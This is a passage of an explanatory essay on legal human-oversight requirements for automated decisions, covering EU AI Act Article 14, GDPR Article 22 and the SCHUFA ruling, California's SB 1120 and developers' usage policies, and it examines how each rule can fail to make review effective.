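The power to disregard a suggestion and the power to stop a system solve different problems. In Allegheny County, a screener who noticed a wrong score could disregard it for that family, but this did not correct the scores on other calls. Someone also needed the authority to switch the tool off until the county repaired it. Article 14 requires that a system stop in a safe state. For a dosing program, a safe state would have to include instructions for patients expecting their next dose.

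Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must enable the overseer to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations for a person's decision. Awareness is a weak requirement, since even physicians who had taken a course on AI made worse decisions when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have met the duty, even if people caught no more errors than before.

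It would also be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. If a benefits officer accepts a wrong fraud warning, the officer may have trusted the software too much, or may have checked the file carefully and been misled by it. In many cases nobody can establish what the right decision was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more broadly that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly check whether a stop button works, but has to observe many decisions to learn whether officers use their authority well.

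Technical standards could make the requirement more precise, for instance by having providers report how many wrong suggestions and how many right ones trained users reject. European standards bodies are writing standards for the Act, and a provider that follows one after its official publication is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), drafts of three standards were out for public comment, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation.

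### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

An invented example shows why the word "separately" matters. Suppose a system reports 100 matches, 20 of them false. Each checker confirms 95 per cent of the true matches and 30 per cent of the false ones.

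| Check | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Two people with unrelated errors | about 72 of 80 | about 2 of 20 |
| Two people who make the same errors | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

If the checkers' errors are unrelated, the second person removes about two thirds of the remaining false matches, but also about four true ones. If the second person follows the first, or if both struggle with the same blurred faces, the extra check achieves nothing. Hiding the first checker's answer would prevent copying, but both checkers could still struggle with the same faces.

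The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. It does not apply in these areas if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force might reasonably argue that a second check takes too long while a suspect is leaving a station, but an asylum office that has weeks to decide could hardly make that argument.

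### When the European duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that already have EU safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so most AI systems that a hospital uses to diagnose or treat patients will probably fall under the later date.

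The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect this classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A company cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by promising that a manager will approve every rejection its hiring software recommends. The draft also treats several connected systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, which prevents a company from splitting a high-risk system into parts that seem harmless.

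The guidelines are not binding. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* reported that the consultation would close on 23 June and that the Commission was expected to finish the guidelines before the duties begin. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version, or separate guidelines on Article 14, by early October 2026.

### Did a person really decide?

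Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

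The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the software proposes. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The welfare caseworker with 200 cases a day would not meet this standard.

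The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA gave her only general information, saying the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank decided on the loan.

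The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling places the duties on the organisation that has the information. Such scoring can still be legal under an exception, and the court left the German court to decide whether a national law provided a valid one.

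Frequent agreement between the score and a bank's decisions does not prove strong influence, just as it did not for the bail recommendations in Dane County, because the bank's staff might have refused most of the same applicants without seeing the score. The ruling does not require banks to test this by hiding some scores, and it sets no percentage at which influence counts as strong.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies beyond credit. A European agency using a tool like Allegheny County's would closely resemble the banks in the SCHUFA case if its staff investigated every family with a high score. If they investigated only slightly more than half of those families, a court could reasonably rule either way. The Commission has proposed wider changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation.

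### Who may deny medical care

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history, their circumstances and what their own doctor recommended. The software must also use information about the individual patient and not rely only on group data. Reliance on group data is the central complaint about nH Predict.

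The law deliberately requires a physician only for denials, so software may still approve care by itself. This fits the expected-cost rule, because a wrong denial may leave a patient without needed treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The law also reduces the number of cases physicians review. If software can safely approve 850 of 1,000 requests, the insurer's physicians can spend their time on the other 150.

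SB 1120 would forbid the one-second denials alleged in the lawsuit against Cigna, but a patient cannot tell from a signed denial letter whether the doctor reviewed the case or for how long. State officials can inspect an insurer's software and how the insurer uses it, so the law's protection depends on whether they also ask for records of the doctors' reviews.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their customers

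AI developers also set conditions for the use of their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance, credit, employment, housing, migration and law enforcement. The policies also forbid tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

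Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific about who the reviewer must be. When a customer uses its models for advice or decisions that directly affect people in areas such as health care, insurance, finance and employment, a qualified professional in the field must review the output before anyone finalises or shares it. The customer must also disclose that it is using AI. Anthropic says these requirements apply to consumer products, not to dealings between businesses, so they may not cover a tool that a hospital provides only to its own physicians.

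Both policies have the advantage of applying in countries that have no comparable law. But they are contract terms that the companies can revise, and an injured patient usually cannot enforce them because the patient has no contract with the developer. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but it will rarely know whether the assigned reviewer actually read an output, because the review takes place in the customer's software or on paper.

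### What each test can miss

| Rule | What it tests | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Whether a clinician can review the basis | The clinician has the evidence and accepts a wrong suggestion without reading it |
| Article 14 | Whether people can understand, disregard and stop the system | Staff know how to override but expect their manager to punish them |
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | Whether software alone made the decision, or a score largely determined it | A person considers the case, but the suggestion misleads them |
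| SB 1120 | Whether a licensed professional decided that care was unnecessary | The professional signs after a few seconds and nobody inspects the records |
| Developers' policies | Whether a person reviewed the output | The customer reports a review that did not happen |

A decision could meet several of these tests and still fail to protect the patient. For example, an insurer's software might recommend ending a patient's rehabilitation after 20 days. The recommendation might go to a licensed physician who sees the patient's records and a clear account of how the software works, has taken a course on automation bias, and can reject the recommendation with one click. But if the insurer counts every extra day against the physician's annual bonus, the physician could read the file, persuade themselves that the case is borderline, and approve the recommendation.

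A rule could cover this case by limiting the penalties for reasonable overrides, or by requiring the insurer to have outside physicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. If the outside physicians would have extended care for 30 of 100 patients and the insurer's physicians did so for only 5, a regulator would have grounds to investigate the bonus scheme. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of wrong suggestions that reviewers must catch, and a single figure would not suit every field. But a regulator could require each organisation to measure and publish the share its reviewers catch in cases where the right answer is available.
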